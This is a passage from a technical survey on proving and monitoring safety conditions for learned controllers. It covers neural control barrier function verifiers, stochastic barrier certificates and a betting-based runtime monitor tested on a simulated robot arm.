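A random rotation rate is almost never exactly zero, so the first test contains no hover states. The nine summary quantities describe rotation partly by its total speed. While the quadrotor is turning, the motors can reduce this speed, which helps to meet the condition, but at hover the speed is already zero. Bhave and Khound knew from their analysis to check hover states. A tester with only the two overall shares, 99.97% and 99.98%, would have judged the functions equally good.

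The statistical bounds on these shares don't help with this problem. For the second set of coordinates, the 95% lower bound at random states is 99.90%, but every flight could still pass through the remaining 0.1% of states.

A high share doesn't guarantee that h stays non-negative in use either. In flights from 576 starting points at rest, the rate condition held at every state the quadrotor visited in the band. The quadrotor never hit an obstacle, but h became negative in every series of tests, and one to seven flights per series entered the 40-centimetre buffer around an obstacle, by up to 25 centimetres. Bhave and Khound attribute this to the controller holding each input for 0.05 seconds.

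The collision-free record also depended on a backup. Before each step, the controller simulated the chosen input and, if h would turn negative, switched to a safer input or braked. The backup acted in 2% to 13% of steps. Without it, 5 of 576 flights ended in a collision. Bhave and Khound state that their result is a statistical estimate and that they have not certified the backup. They trained each function with only one seed and tested it only on stationary spheres.

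In a more demanding test, the quadrotor started close to an obstacle and moving towards it. The function h covered 48 of the 288 starts, and none of those 48 led to a collision, so the 95% upper bound on the false-safe rate for this kind of start is about 6%. The function covered 47% of the starts from which braking alone would have prevented a collision.

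## Proving the conditions everywhere

The conditions may fail between sampled states even if every sample passes. To cover every state, a verifier (a program that searches for a proof) divides the state space into a finite number of cells. For each cell, it calculates bounds that hold for every state inside.

### Accept, reject or split

The limits give a range for h, for its gradient and for the system's velocity, and together these give a range for the residual ḣ + κ(h). Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, then do one of three things:

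- They accept the cell if h is negative throughout it, or if it contains no unsafe state and the lowest possible residual is at least zero.
- They reject the function if the limits show that some state in the cell has h ≥ 0 and is either unsafe or has a negative residual. That state is a counterexample.
- Otherwise the cell is undecided, so they split it and check the parts.

As a small example, take a cart with position p and velocity v whose controller sets the acceleration to −p − 2v. The barrier function is a network with one hidden neuron, h = 0.5 − tanh(p + v), and κ(h) = h. In the cell where p runs from 0.2 to 0.4 and v from 0.1 to 0.3, interval arithmetic gives:

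1. The sum p + v lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so h lies between −0.10 and 0.21.
2. Both components of the gradient equal −(1 − tanh²(p + v)), which lies between −0.92 and −0.63.
3. The velocity ṗ = v lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and v̇ = −p − 2v between −1.0 and −0.4. Their sum lies between −0.9 and −0.1.
4. Therefore ḣ is at least 0.63 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the residual is at least 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04.

The highest possible residual is about 1.03, so the cell is undecided. The actual residual is at least 0.34 throughout the cell, but interval arithmetic misses this because it combines v = 0.3 in ṗ with v = 0.1 in v̇, and no state has both. Splitting the cell at v = 0.2 reduces the error and gives lower bounds of 0.11 and 0.09 for the two halves, so the verifier accepts both.

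If the controller always returned zero acceleration, the verifier would find counterexamples to the rate condition. In the cell where p is between 0.34 and 0.35 and v is between 0.18 and 0.19, h is positive and the residual is at most −0.11. This disproves the condition only for the chosen κ.

### Solvers and exact enumeration

Satisfiability solvers such as dReal and Z3 take the conditions as one logical formula and search for a state that breaks it. If the solver proves that none exists, the function is valid. The solver needs explicit equations for the system, and the search slows down abruptly as the network grows. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) tested dReal on two networks, each with two inputs and a single hidden layer. It took 1.27 seconds for the network with 32 neurons and had not finished after three hours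 for the one with 64.

Their own method works only for ReLU networks, whose neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In any region where the same neurons are active, such a network is linear, so its gradient is constant. The method lists every such region that meets the boundary h = 0 and checks each one by solving a small optimisation problem. It verified the 64-neuron network in 2 seconds and one with 1,024 neurons in 108 seconds.

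Checking the pieces separately isn't enough, because the gradient of h jumps where they meet. Zhang and colleagues give an example with ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂ and h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, with an unbounded input u. The set h ≥ 0 is a diamond with its top corner at (0, 1). Just to the right of that corner, ḣ ≥ 0 requires u to be about −5 or less. Just to the left, it requires u to be about 5 or more. Each piece therefore has inputs that work, but at the corner ẋ₂ = 5 whatever the input, so the state leaves the diamond. The method therefore also checks every place where pieces meet on the boundary.

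A year later, *SEEV* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues) made the enumeration faster. Its search starts from one piece on the boundary and moves to its neighbours, and tries simple sufficient tests before exact ones. The method also trains the network to have fewer pieces on the boundary. For a spacecraft with six state variables and a network with four layers of eight neurons, this training cut the number of boundary pieces from 6,218 to 627 without reducing coverage. Even without that reduction, verifying a network of this size took 60 seconds, against 299 for the 2023 method. Exact verification of networks without ReLU's linear pieces remains an open problem, according to *SEEV*.

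### Linear bounds

For smooth activation functions such as tanh, Vertovec and colleagues replace ranges with linear bounds, which describe how a quantity varies with the state. In the cart example, a linear bound keeps ṗ + v̇ = −p − v as one expression, which is at most −0.3. The lower limit on the residual is then 0.09, and the verifier accepts the original cell without splitting it.

Bounding ḣ is harder than bounding h because ḣ is a product of the gradient and the velocity, and the gradient is itself a product of one factor per layer. The method uses a McCormick relaxation for these products. If a and b are never below a₀ and b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and therefore

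ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀

The right side is linear in a and b. The method approximates the dynamics with a first-order Taylor expansion and bounds the error. The cells are simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents). A linear function has its minimum over a simplex at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. When a cell is undecided, the method cuts it across its longest edge.

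The tests used six benchmarks, four of which have only two state variables. The method certified 100% of the state space on each.

| Benchmark | Neurons in hidden layers | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| Second | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| Third | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | Timed out |
| Fourth | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
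| Fifth | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | Not applicable |
| Cart-pole | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | Not applicable |

On the first two benchmarks, the method was more than 300 times as fast as dReal on the same networks. Some of the speedup comes from checking many cells at once on a graphics card, though the card had only 6 gigabytes of memory.

### The cost of dimension

The cart-pole network is much smaller than the one with 128, 256 and 128 neurons, but it needed over 300 times as many regions. The cart-pole has four state variables: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and rotation rate of the pole. Three million regions give only about 42 divisions per variable, since 42⁴ is about 3.1 million. Dividing two variables this finely would require about 1,800 regions. Dividing the 12 variables of a quadrotor this finely would require about 3 × 10¹⁹ regions, which would take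 more than 600 million years to compute at the speed of the cart-pole test.

Adaptive splitting can need fewer cells than this estimate, because large cells suffice where the conditions hold by a wide margin. Vertovec and colleagues found that most splitting happened where h or the residual was close to zero. But the boundary h = 0 has only one dimension fewer than the state space, so for a quadrotor it still has 11 dimensions.

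Exact enumeration has the same problem. For the spacecraft with six variables, Zhang and colleagues had to check 207,405 pieces of a network with three layers of 32 neurons, which took nearly four hours. They say the dimension of the system affects the amount of computation most.

### Sampling with a Lipschitz bound

Samples can support a proof if something limits how much the residual changes between them. Suppose the residual is at least δ at a sampled state and changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then it is non-negative at every state within δ/L of the sample. On a grid with spacing d and n state variables, no state is more than d√n/2 from the nearest grid point, so the samples prove the rate condition if

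d ≤ 2δ/(L√n)

Halving the margin δ halves the permitted spacing. This multiplies the number of samples by 4 for two variables and by 4,096 for twelve.

For discrete-time systems, *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) reduces the number of samples by spacing them further apart deep inside the set. A state there can't reach the boundary in one step, so a less precise bound is enough. In an example with two state variables, the permitted distance to the nearest sample is about 12 times as large in the deepest part as at the edge, which lowered the number of samples from 2.79 million to 274,000.

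Their certificate covers the closed loop with a learned control law, but its proof needs an upper limit on how fast the closed loop's next state changes with its current state, and they did not prove one. They estimated it by comparing sampled pairs of states, which can only give a lower limit on the maximum rate. If the control law is steeper somewhere between the samples, the certificate can be wrong without any sample showing it.

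*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) learns the barrier function from recorded single steps of the system, without using equations for it. The recorded states are the corners of simplices, and the function is linear on each simplex. The condition must hold at the corners with a margin that grows with the size of the simplex. This paper too assumes a known Lipschitz constant, and it demonstrates the method on systems with two state variables.

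### Training until a proof succeeds

When a verifier rejects a function, the counterexample is useful training data. In counterexample-guided training, the engineer trains the function on sampled states, runs the verifier, adds any counterexamples to the samples and trains again. *SEEV* and the software tool FOSSIL both do this.

The verifier checks every state each time the controller is retrained, so a proof for the tenth version is as good as one for the first. By contrast, repeatedly repairing a controller and rerunning a statistical test weakens the eventual result. But the loop of retraining and verification may never finish, because retraining can fix a violation at one state and cause one at another.

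*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) puts the verification inside the training loss. The method propagates whole sets of states through the network, rather than single states, and penalises the worst value that any state in the set could have. It also computes an enclosure of the barrier's boundary at every training step, because the boundary moves as the weights change. A loss of zero therefore proves the conditions for every state, not only for sampled ones.

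The method found a proof in all ten attempts on each of 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables. For a linear system with eight variables, it took 1.0 second on average, while FOSSIL took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten attempts. FOSSIL was faster on a benchmark with exponential dynamics, taking 0.1 seconds compared with 19 for the method.

The perfect success rate depended on choosing a suitable network and suitable settings for the boundary enclosure. In further tests on the exponential benchmark, a network with one linear layer failed in every attempt, and deeper networks succeeded at most nine times in ten. A failed attempt does not show that the system is unsafe. The networks in those tests had at most ten neurons per layer, so the speed in nine dimensions is not evidence that the method would be fast on large networks.

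The methods differ in what they need to know about the system:

| Method | Barrier function | Required knowledge of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solver | Small networks | Explicit equations, usually including the controller |
| Exact enumeration | ReLU networks | Equations in which the input enters linearly, and the input limits |
| Linear bound propagation | Most common activation functions | The same, plus bounds on the error of a linear approximation |
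| Set-based training | A network trained by this method | Closed-loop equations that can be bounded over a set |
| Lipschitz sampling | Any function with a known Lipschitz constant | The next state from each sampled state, and a true Lipschitz constant |

### A certified share below 100%

The certified share is the proportion of the state space, or of the boundary, where the verifier has proved the conditions. If it is 98%, the other 2% may contain violations or may only be undecided, so a report should give separate figures for rejected and undecided cells. Splitting cells into smaller ones can reduce only the undecided share.

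Some cells stay undecided no matter how small they are. In the lane example, full opposite lock gives ḣ = 0 at the boundary, so the residual there is exactly zero. Even a slight overestimate in the calculation then puts the lower limit below zero. Functions that meet the condition with a positive margin are much easier to verify.

Where the uncertified cells lie matters more than how many there are. If they all lie well inside the set and the whole boundary is certified, the boundary argument still proves the set forward-invariant for a smooth enough closed loop. But a single uncertified cell touching the boundary leaves invariance unproven, even when the certified share is 99.99%.

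The certified share, like validity, should be reported with a measure of coverage, because a verifier immediately accepts every cell where h is negative.

### Bounding the volume that may escape

When a full proof fails, an engineer can still bound the size of the possible failure. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, train a neural controller for a rectangular robot that moves and turns in two rooms joined by a corridor. They divide the robot's positions and headings into cells. For each cell, they bound the controller's output with interval arithmetic and calculate a box that contains every state the robot could reach in one step. The bound on the failure is the volume of these boxes that lies outside the certified safe cells. Training penalises this volume while still fitting the controller to 500 recorded safe paths.

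Fifty rounds of retraining reduced the bound for all three controllers in the test:

| Hidden layers | Cell width | Cells after first refinement | Reduction in volume bound | Reduction in cells that may escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of 50 neurons | 0.1 m | 6,990 | 84.6% | 31.6% |
| Three of 50 neurons | 0.25 m | 1,180 | 54.4% | 15.3% |
| Two of 50 neurons | 0.1 m | 5,536 | 30.9% | 9.5% |

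In exchange, the controllers fitted the recorded paths slightly worse, with a loss 6% to 7% higher than before.

Vlantis and colleagues describe the volume as a bound on the starting states that may escape, but strictly it measures where the robot could land. The two should be close here because the robot moves only a little at each step, but a system that squeezes many states together could send a large set of starting states into a small unsafe region. The percentages also describe the bound, not the true volume, so some of the reduction may come from controllers that are easier to bound.

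Unlike a certified share, this bound improves when a box crosses into unsafe states by a smaller amount. It also shows where the robot might escape, so the engineer can see where to improve the controller or add a restriction. But the bound covers only a single step. A nonzero volume doesn't limit how many starting states eventually lead to a collision, since the robot may return to the uncertified region on every trip. A bound of zero proves that the safe cells are forward-invariant.

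### What the proof covers

The cart-pole proof lets the verifier pick the best force of up to 10 newtons. Like any proof for a control barrier function, it doesn't show that a learned controller would pick a safe force.

Zhang and colleagues' barrier function for an aircraft avoiding a tree trunk passed exact enumeration but failed in dReal, which checked it together with a particular steering rule. At the state dReal found, h is 0.0033. With no steering input, ḣ is 0.0095, so a safe input exists, but with the steering rule, ḣ is −1.30. With κ(h) = γh, the rule would satisfy the rate condition there only if γ were at least 394 per second. In their 2023 paper, they count the rejection as a false negative because the barrier function is valid, but it is a useful warning for an engineer who plans to use the steering rule on its own.

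One option is to add a safety filter that uses the same barrier function and input limits as the proof. If the barrier function is a ReLU function, the filter also has to handle states where several linear pieces meet. Zhang and colleagues solve a separate quadratic program for each piece and use the solution closest to the original input.

The alternative is to verify the closed loop with the controller in it, as Mulagaleti and Del Prete do, and also Vlantis and colleagues. This checks the network's actual behavior and needs no filter in operation. But the verifier has to bound the controller as well, which makes the limits looser, and retraining the controller invalidates the proof.

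Both kinds of proof hold only inside the region that the verifier divided. For the cart-pole, Vertovec and colleagues examined pole angles up to 30 degrees, but their safe set restricts only the cart's position. The formula they check doesn't require h to be negative when the pole reaches 30 degrees. The pole could therefore fall past that angle while h is still positive, and the proof would no longer apply. Treating the edges of the examined region as unsafe fixes this problem.

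Every proof is also about a model of the system. An engineer can allow for a bounded model error by widening the range for the velocity. In the cart example, suppose the real acceleration can differ from the model's by up to 0.1. The lower limits on the residual in the two half-cells fall from 0.11 and 0.09 to 0.03 and 0.02. They stay positive, so the verifier still accepts both half-cells. With an error of up to 0.2, both limits are negative, so the verifier has to split the cells again.

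## Barrier conditions under noise and during operation

Widening the velocity range works only if the model error has a known bound. Engineers often model gusts, wheel slip or motor jitter as Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so they cannot prove that the system will never leave the safe set. They can still prove an upper bound on the probability that it leaves.

### The stochastic barrier certificate

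For a system that moves in steps, a stochastic barrier certificate is a function B that meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
3. E[B(x_{k+1}) | x_k = x] ≤ B(x) at every other state.

The left side of the third condition is the expected value of B one step after the state x. Unlike h, B is low where the system is safe and high where it is in danger. It may rise in any particular step, as long as it doesn't rise on average. If all three conditions hold, then

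P(never unsafe) ≥ 1 − B(x₀)

To see why, follow a run for N steps and freeze the state if it becomes unsafe. B then never rises in expectation, so its expected final value is at most B(x₀). Frozen runs end with B ≥ 1 and all others with B ≥ 0, so the expected final value is also at least the probability that the run became unsafe. Therefore

P(unsafe within N steps) ≤ E[B(x_N)] ≤ B(x₀)

This holds for every N, so it also holds for a run that never ends. The general result is Ville's inequality (1939). If M is a non-negative supermartingale, meaning a non-negative quantity that never rises in expectation, the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most M₀/λ.

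Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, give a small example. The state x must stay between −1 and 1, and it moves by

x_{k+1} = (0.5 + 1.5ξ) · x(1 − x²)

where ξ is random and uniform between −1 and 1. Take B = x². The average of (0.5 + 1.5ξ)² is exactly 1, so the expected next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², which is never more than x². A run that starts at 0.1 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever leaving, and one that starts at 0.4 at most a 16% chance.

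The result bounds the probability of a violation per run without any test runs, but the third condition must hold at every safe state. Some definitions, such as the one in *LUCID* (2025), require only that at least one available action satisfy it. The bound then applies only to a controller that picks such an action, as with a control barrier function.

### A bound for a fixed number of steps

Noise often makes it impossible to find a B that never rises on average. A weaker condition lets B rise by up to c per step in expectation:

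E[B(x_{k+1}) | x_k = x] ≤ B(x) + c

For a run of N steps, let W_k = B(x_k) + c(N − k). In each step the first term rises by at most c on average and the second falls by exactly c, so W never rises in expectation. It stays non-negative up to step N, and it is at least 1 whenever the state is unsafe. The argument used for B now gives

P(exit within N steps) ≤ W₀ = B(x₀) + cN

With B(x₀) = 0.01, c = 0.0001 and N = 1,000, the bound is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. Nearly all of it comes from the length of the run. After 9,900 steps, or just over three minutes at 50 steps per second, the bound reaches 1, so it contains no information.

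### Why noise can rule out safety for ever

A better B can't always remove the dependence on time. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, point out that a system with unbounded disturbances leaves a bounded set with probability 1 if it runs forever, because eventually one disturbance is large enough to push it out in a single step. If the chance of this is at least one in a million per step, a system that takes 50 steps per second has at most a 37% chance of staying in the set for 5.6 hours. For such a system, any B with c = 0 must have B(x₀) ≥ 1, so it gives no useful bound on the probability of leaving the set. The example with B = x² avoids the problem because its noise is bounded and shrinks as x approaches zero.

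In continuous time, keeping the expected rate of change of h at or above −h wherever h > 0 does not guarantee that the system stays safe with probability 1. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) claimed that it does, but *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a counterexample. It uses Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time, with h = x. The expected rate of change is zero, so the condition holds at every x > 0, but the state can still cross zero. If it starts at x = 1 and its standard deviation after one second is 1, it has a 32% chance of crossing within that second and is certain to cross eventually.

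The corrected condition requires a push away from the boundary that grows without limit as h approaches zero, which no real motor can deliver. Even an unlimited push can fail if it grows too slowly. So and colleagues show that, under constant noise, a push proportional to 1/√h still leaves some chance of reaching the boundary, while a strong enough push proportional to 1/h does not.

### How loose the bounds are

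The true probability of a violation can be far below the bound. In the example with B = x², the random factor lies between −1 and 2, and x(1 − x²) never exceeds 0.385 in absolute value. After one step, x is therefore always within 0.77 of zero, so the true probability of leaving the safe set is zero from every safe start, although the bound from x = 0.4 is 16%.

A different B, equal to 0 on safe states and 1 on unsafe ones, would prove the exact answer here. But the same B is useless in an example from *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023), where a state at the edge of the safe set has about a 50% chance of leaving it. Since c must cover the worst state, it is about 0.5. The guaranteed probability of safety falls by c at every step, even if the system hardly ever visits that state, so the guarantee is 0. For the same system, a fourth-degree polynomial B guarantees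 82.75% over ten steps.

Dynamic programming can compute the safety probability exactly, but *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) notes that this is generally too demanding, so engineers accept a lower bound that takes less computation. Another option is to relax the third condition, as *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) does with conditions that span several steps or several functions. These can give better bounds with simpler functions.

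Cosner and colleagues instead apply the stepwise barrier condition in expectation, E[h(x_{k+1})] ≥ (1 − γ)h(x_k). If h never exceeds M, let V_k = (1 − γ)^(N−k) h(x_k)/M. V never falls in expectation and never exceeds 1, so 1 − V is a non-negative supermartingale, and it is above 1 whenever h < 0. Ville's inequality gives

P(exit within N steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − γ)ᴺ h(x₀)/M

With γ = 0.05, this bound is 72% after 25 steps and 99.4% after 100, even from the safest possible start. The condition therefore guarantees little unless the engineer also uses information about the size of the noise.

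To meet this condition, a controller must also compute the expected value of h, which can be lower than h at the expected next state. For example, if h = 1 − x² and the next x has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, h at the mean is 0.19, but the expected value of h is 0.10.

### Certificates for learned systems

An early step towards certificates for learned systems was *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022), where the closed loop is a neural network plus Gaussian noise. Mazouz and colleagues cut the safe set into regions, bounded the network in each region with linear functions, and searched for the fourth-degree polynomial B with the lowest bound. With 480 regions, they guaranteed a safety probability of 99.5% for a pendulum model with one hidden layer, but only 12.4% for one with five. Using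 1,920 regions raised the guarantee for the five-layer model to 49.2%. The published values of c fit a horizon of only one step, so the same certificates would guarantee less over longer runs.

Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a model of the noisy system and a barrier function h together. Their model predictive controller discards every planned action sequence that breaks the barrier condition in expectation (with γ = 0.05). They tested the controller in simulation on three vehicles and two tasks: driving in a circle between walls and reaching a goal among obstacles. For each of the six combinations of vehicle and task, they trained five controllers and ran each for 200 episodes. Every episode was safe, and in the goal task the controllers reached the goal in at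 least 98% of episodes. None of the four other methods was safe in all six combinations.

The proved bounds are much weaker than this record. For one episode of a car driving in a circle, Kaypak and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the probability of an exit within the next 25, 40 and 50 steps. An earlier bound, which uses the largest possible drop in h in a single step, stayed close to 100% throughout. Their own bound assumes a smaller drop and adds the probability that any step exceeds it. It was close to zero for 25 steps (half a second), but for 40 and 50 steps it rose whenever the car came near a wall.

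One reason is the factor (1 − γ)ᴺ, which reduces the current margin's contribution to the bound as the number of steps N grows. With γ = 0.05, the factor is 28% over 25 steps, 8% over 50, and almost zero over a 1,000-step episode. By contrast, 200 test episodes without a safety violation gave one controller a 95% upper confidence bound of 1.5% on the probability of a violation per episode. The certificate covers any starting state where its conditions hold, while the test covers only starting states sampled the same way as those tested. The certificate's calculation also used the true noise distribution, which a controller with a learned model would not have.

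In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026) use the bound with c, which they credit to a 1967 book by Harold Kushner. They learn B from the transitions that the controller collects during training and estimate c from the same data.

| Simulated system | State variables | Guaranteed safety probability | Average cost in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
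| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 97.2% | 0 |
| Hopper | 11 | 95.8% | 0 |
| Walker | 17 | 91.5% | 0 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 87.2% | 0 |
| Ant | 27 | 72.9% | 0 |
| Pendulum swing | 3 | 64.3% | 7.8 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 57.2% | 18.2 |

Five of the controllers had no violations in testing, although the guarantee for the ant allows them in up to 27% of runs. The guarantees hold only with a chosen level of confidence, because B and c come from a finite sample. Majumdar and colleagues may also calculate c incorrectly. Their printed formula takes the minimum over states, but the condition has to hold at the worst state. If their software follows the formula, c is too small and the guaranteed probabilities are too high.

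### Betting against the certificate

A learned B may violate the third condition somewhere from the start, or a change in the environment may cause a violation later. Cao and colleagues test the condition while the system runs, using only the observed values of B, so their monitor needs no model of the dynamics.

The test works like a gambler who bets that B will rise. The gambler starts with a stake of M₀ = 1. Before each step, the monitor chooses a bet size λ ≥ 0, and after the step it multiplies the stake by

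1 + λ · (change in B)

If the certificate is valid, the expected change in B is zero or negative, so each factor is at most 1 on average and no betting strategy can make money in expectation. Because B can't fall below zero, the monitor can keep the stake from becoming negative by keeping λ at or below 1/B. The stake is then a non-negative supermartingale. The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/δ, and by Ville's inequality the probability of a false alarm is at most δ.

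At a false-alarm level of δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If the stake grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, it reaches 19.2 after 31 steps and 21.1 after 32, so the alarm comes at step 32. This happens, for example, if B starts at 0.01 and rises by 10% per step while the monitor uses the maximum bet, λ = 1/B. At the alarm, B is still only 0.21.

The monitor can check after every step, and the engineer can stop the run at any time, without weakening the guarantee. Ville's inequality limits the probability that the stake ever reaches a high value, so it covers every check at once. With an ordinary test, each additional check would be another chance to raise a false alarm.

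Cao and colleagues note that the method extends to other barrier conditions. For a certificate that lets B rise by c per step, the monitor would bet on the change in B minus c, with λ at most 1/(B + c).

### How much to bet and when to raise the alarm

If the monitor always bets the maximum, the factors cancel and the stake is B(x_t)/B(x₀). Cao and colleagues call this direct monitoring. The level of B that triggers the alarm depends heavily on the starting state. With δ = 0.05, the alarm comes when B reaches 20 times its starting value, so a run that starts at B = 0.1 would trigger it only at B = 2, twice the level that marks unsafe states.

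Their adaptive bet depends on recent changes in B instead. Let d_t be the change at step t. The monitor keeps two running sums in which older changes count for less:

S_t = 0.92 · S_{t−1} + d_t and Q_t = 0.92 · Q_{t−1} + d_t²

It then sets the bet λ to S_t/Q_t, or to zero if S_t is negative, and caps it at the smaller of 1/B and 100. The ratio comes from a rule for maximizing the stake's growth rate. For small bets, the logarithm of the factor 1 + λd is about λd − λ²d²/2, whose average is highest when λ equals the mean of d divided by the mean of d².

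If B keeps rising, S_t is large and the monitor bets heavily. If B moves up and down at random, S_t stays near zero and the bets are small. While B falls, the monitor stops betting and keeps the evidence it has. Without the discount, S_t would equal the total change in B since the start, and an early fall could hide a later rise. The false-alarm guarantee holds for any discount and any cap because the bet depends only on past data. The discount and cap affect only how quickly the monitor detects an invalid certificate.

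The engineer can also vary the threshold over a run of K steps. At step t the threshold is

a^(K−t) / δ

With a = 1 the threshold is constant. With a > 1 it starts high and falls to 1/δ at the end, which prevents alarms caused by brief disturbances early in the run. Since it never falls below 1/δ, the false-alarm probability is still at most δ. With a < 1 the threshold starts below 1/δ, so alarms come earlier, but the bound on this probability rises to δ · a^(−(K−1)).

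Cao and colleagues mostly use K = 400. For δ = 0.05, their high early threshold falls from about 1,100 to 20, and their low one rises from about 7.4 to 20. The low one raises the limit on the false-alarm probability from 5% to 13.6%. They prove that no threshold that dips below 1/δ can keep this probability at δ for every possible evidence process.

### Valid and invalid certificates

Cao and colleagues tested two valid certificates and two invalid ones. The valid ones are B = x² for the earlier example and a tenth-degree polynomial for an oscillator with two state variables. The first invalid one is the same polynomial, which became invalid when they added a random push to the oscillator from step 100 onwards. The second is a neural network that they trained, together with a neural controller, for a different oscillator. They confirmed that both are invalid by finding a state for each where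 the expected next value of B is higher than the current one.

For each case they drew 1,000 starting states and simulated 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each. With δ = 5% and the constant threshold, the results were:

| Certificate | Alarm rate at worst start, direct | Alarm rate at worst start, adaptive | Starts with alarm rate above 5%, direct | Starts with alarm rate above 5%, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
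| Valid, B = x² | 4.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Valid, oscillator | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invalid, oscillator with push | 100% | 92.0% | 18.1% | 82.1% |
| Invalid, neural network | 69.4% | 96.3% | 24.0% | 79.0% |

The valid certificates stayed within the 5% limit from every start. For the invalid certificates, direct monitoring worked well from a minority of starts, mainly those with a low initial B, while the adaptive bet worked from about four in five. With the low early threshold, the worst alarm rate for B = x² was 11.4% under direct monitoring and 3.5% under the adaptive bet, both within the 13.6% limit.

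An alarm can be correct even when the system is not about to leave the safe set. On the oscillator with the added push, the adaptive monitor with the high early threshold raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, yet none of those runs left the safe set. The alarms were correct because the certificate no longer held, and retraining B alone removed them.

With the neural certificate, 42.9% of runs became unsafe. Stopping each run at the alarm lowered this to 22.7%, so more than half of the violations came without an earlier alarm. The monitor also needed about 300 steps to accumulate enough evidence to reach the threshold for this certificate. In runs limited to 100 steps, it raised no alarms, although the certificate was invalid from the first step. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't prove that the certificate is valid, let alone that the system is safe.

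### A robot arm with a protective stop

The largest test used π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, which is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It controlled a simulated robot arm in three tasks: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if it left a fixed workspace box. For each task, Cao and colleagues trained B on 20 runs without faults, then froze it.

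The experiment tested six faults. Three rotated the policy's movement commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, one combined the 90-degree rotation with a motor that ignored small commands, and two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. With ten starting states per task, this gave 180 faulty runs of up to 300 steps, or 15 seconds. When an alarm went off, the arm stopped and locked its brakes. Because a missed exit is serious, the experiment used δ = 0.1 with the low early threshold, so the guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm to about 27% per run rather than 10%.

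| 180 faulty runs | No stop | Stop at alarm | Corrected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the box | 83 | 19 | 1 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 10 | 101 |

The monitor raised no alarms in 30 fault-free runs. Evaluating B and updating the stake added an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step, nearly all of it from evaluating B. This is less than 1% of the 50 milliseconds between commands.

The stop prevented 64 of the 83 exits. Most of the others happened too quickly for it to act. Under the larger rotations in the bowl task and the stronger force in the drawer task, the arm often left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. Requiring stronger evidence early in the run increased the number of runs that left the box from 40, with the constant threshold, to 65.

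The monitor also stopped many runs that would have stayed in the box. Without the stop, 137 runs had an alarm and 83 left the box, so at least 54 runs had an alarm but never left. Under the 10-newton force, half of the 30 runs had an alarm, but none left the box. The stop is therefore useful where an unnecessary halt does little harm.

Stopping does not help the robot finish its task. The improvement in the last column came from a correction to the policy's commands, which the team fitted to three extra runs per fault and task. The robot still left the box once and failed to complete 79 of the 180 runs.

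In this test, B took 134 numbers from the simulator, including the exact positions of the objects. A real robot would have to estimate many of them from its sensors. Cao and colleagues list partly observed systems as future work, along with continuous-time systems, where the state could cross a boundary and return between two readings. They also call for further study of how quickly the monitor detects an invalid certificate and how often it does so before a violation.

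### More than one episode

The stake resets to 1 at the start of each episode, so the false-alarm guarantee applies to each episode separately. With δ = 5%, a robot with a valid certificate could average up to 50 false alarms per 1,000 episodes.

The engineer can again use the Bonferroni correction to limit the chance of any false alarm across all episodes. With 1,000 episodes and a total of 5%, each gets 0.005%, and the threshold rises from 20 to 20,000. A steady factor of 1.1 then takes 104 steps to trigger the alarm instead of 32. If the number of episodes is unknown, the engineer can give half of δ to the first episode, a quarter to the second, and so on. The total never exceeds δ, but the threshold doubles with each episode and exceeds 20,000 by the tenth.
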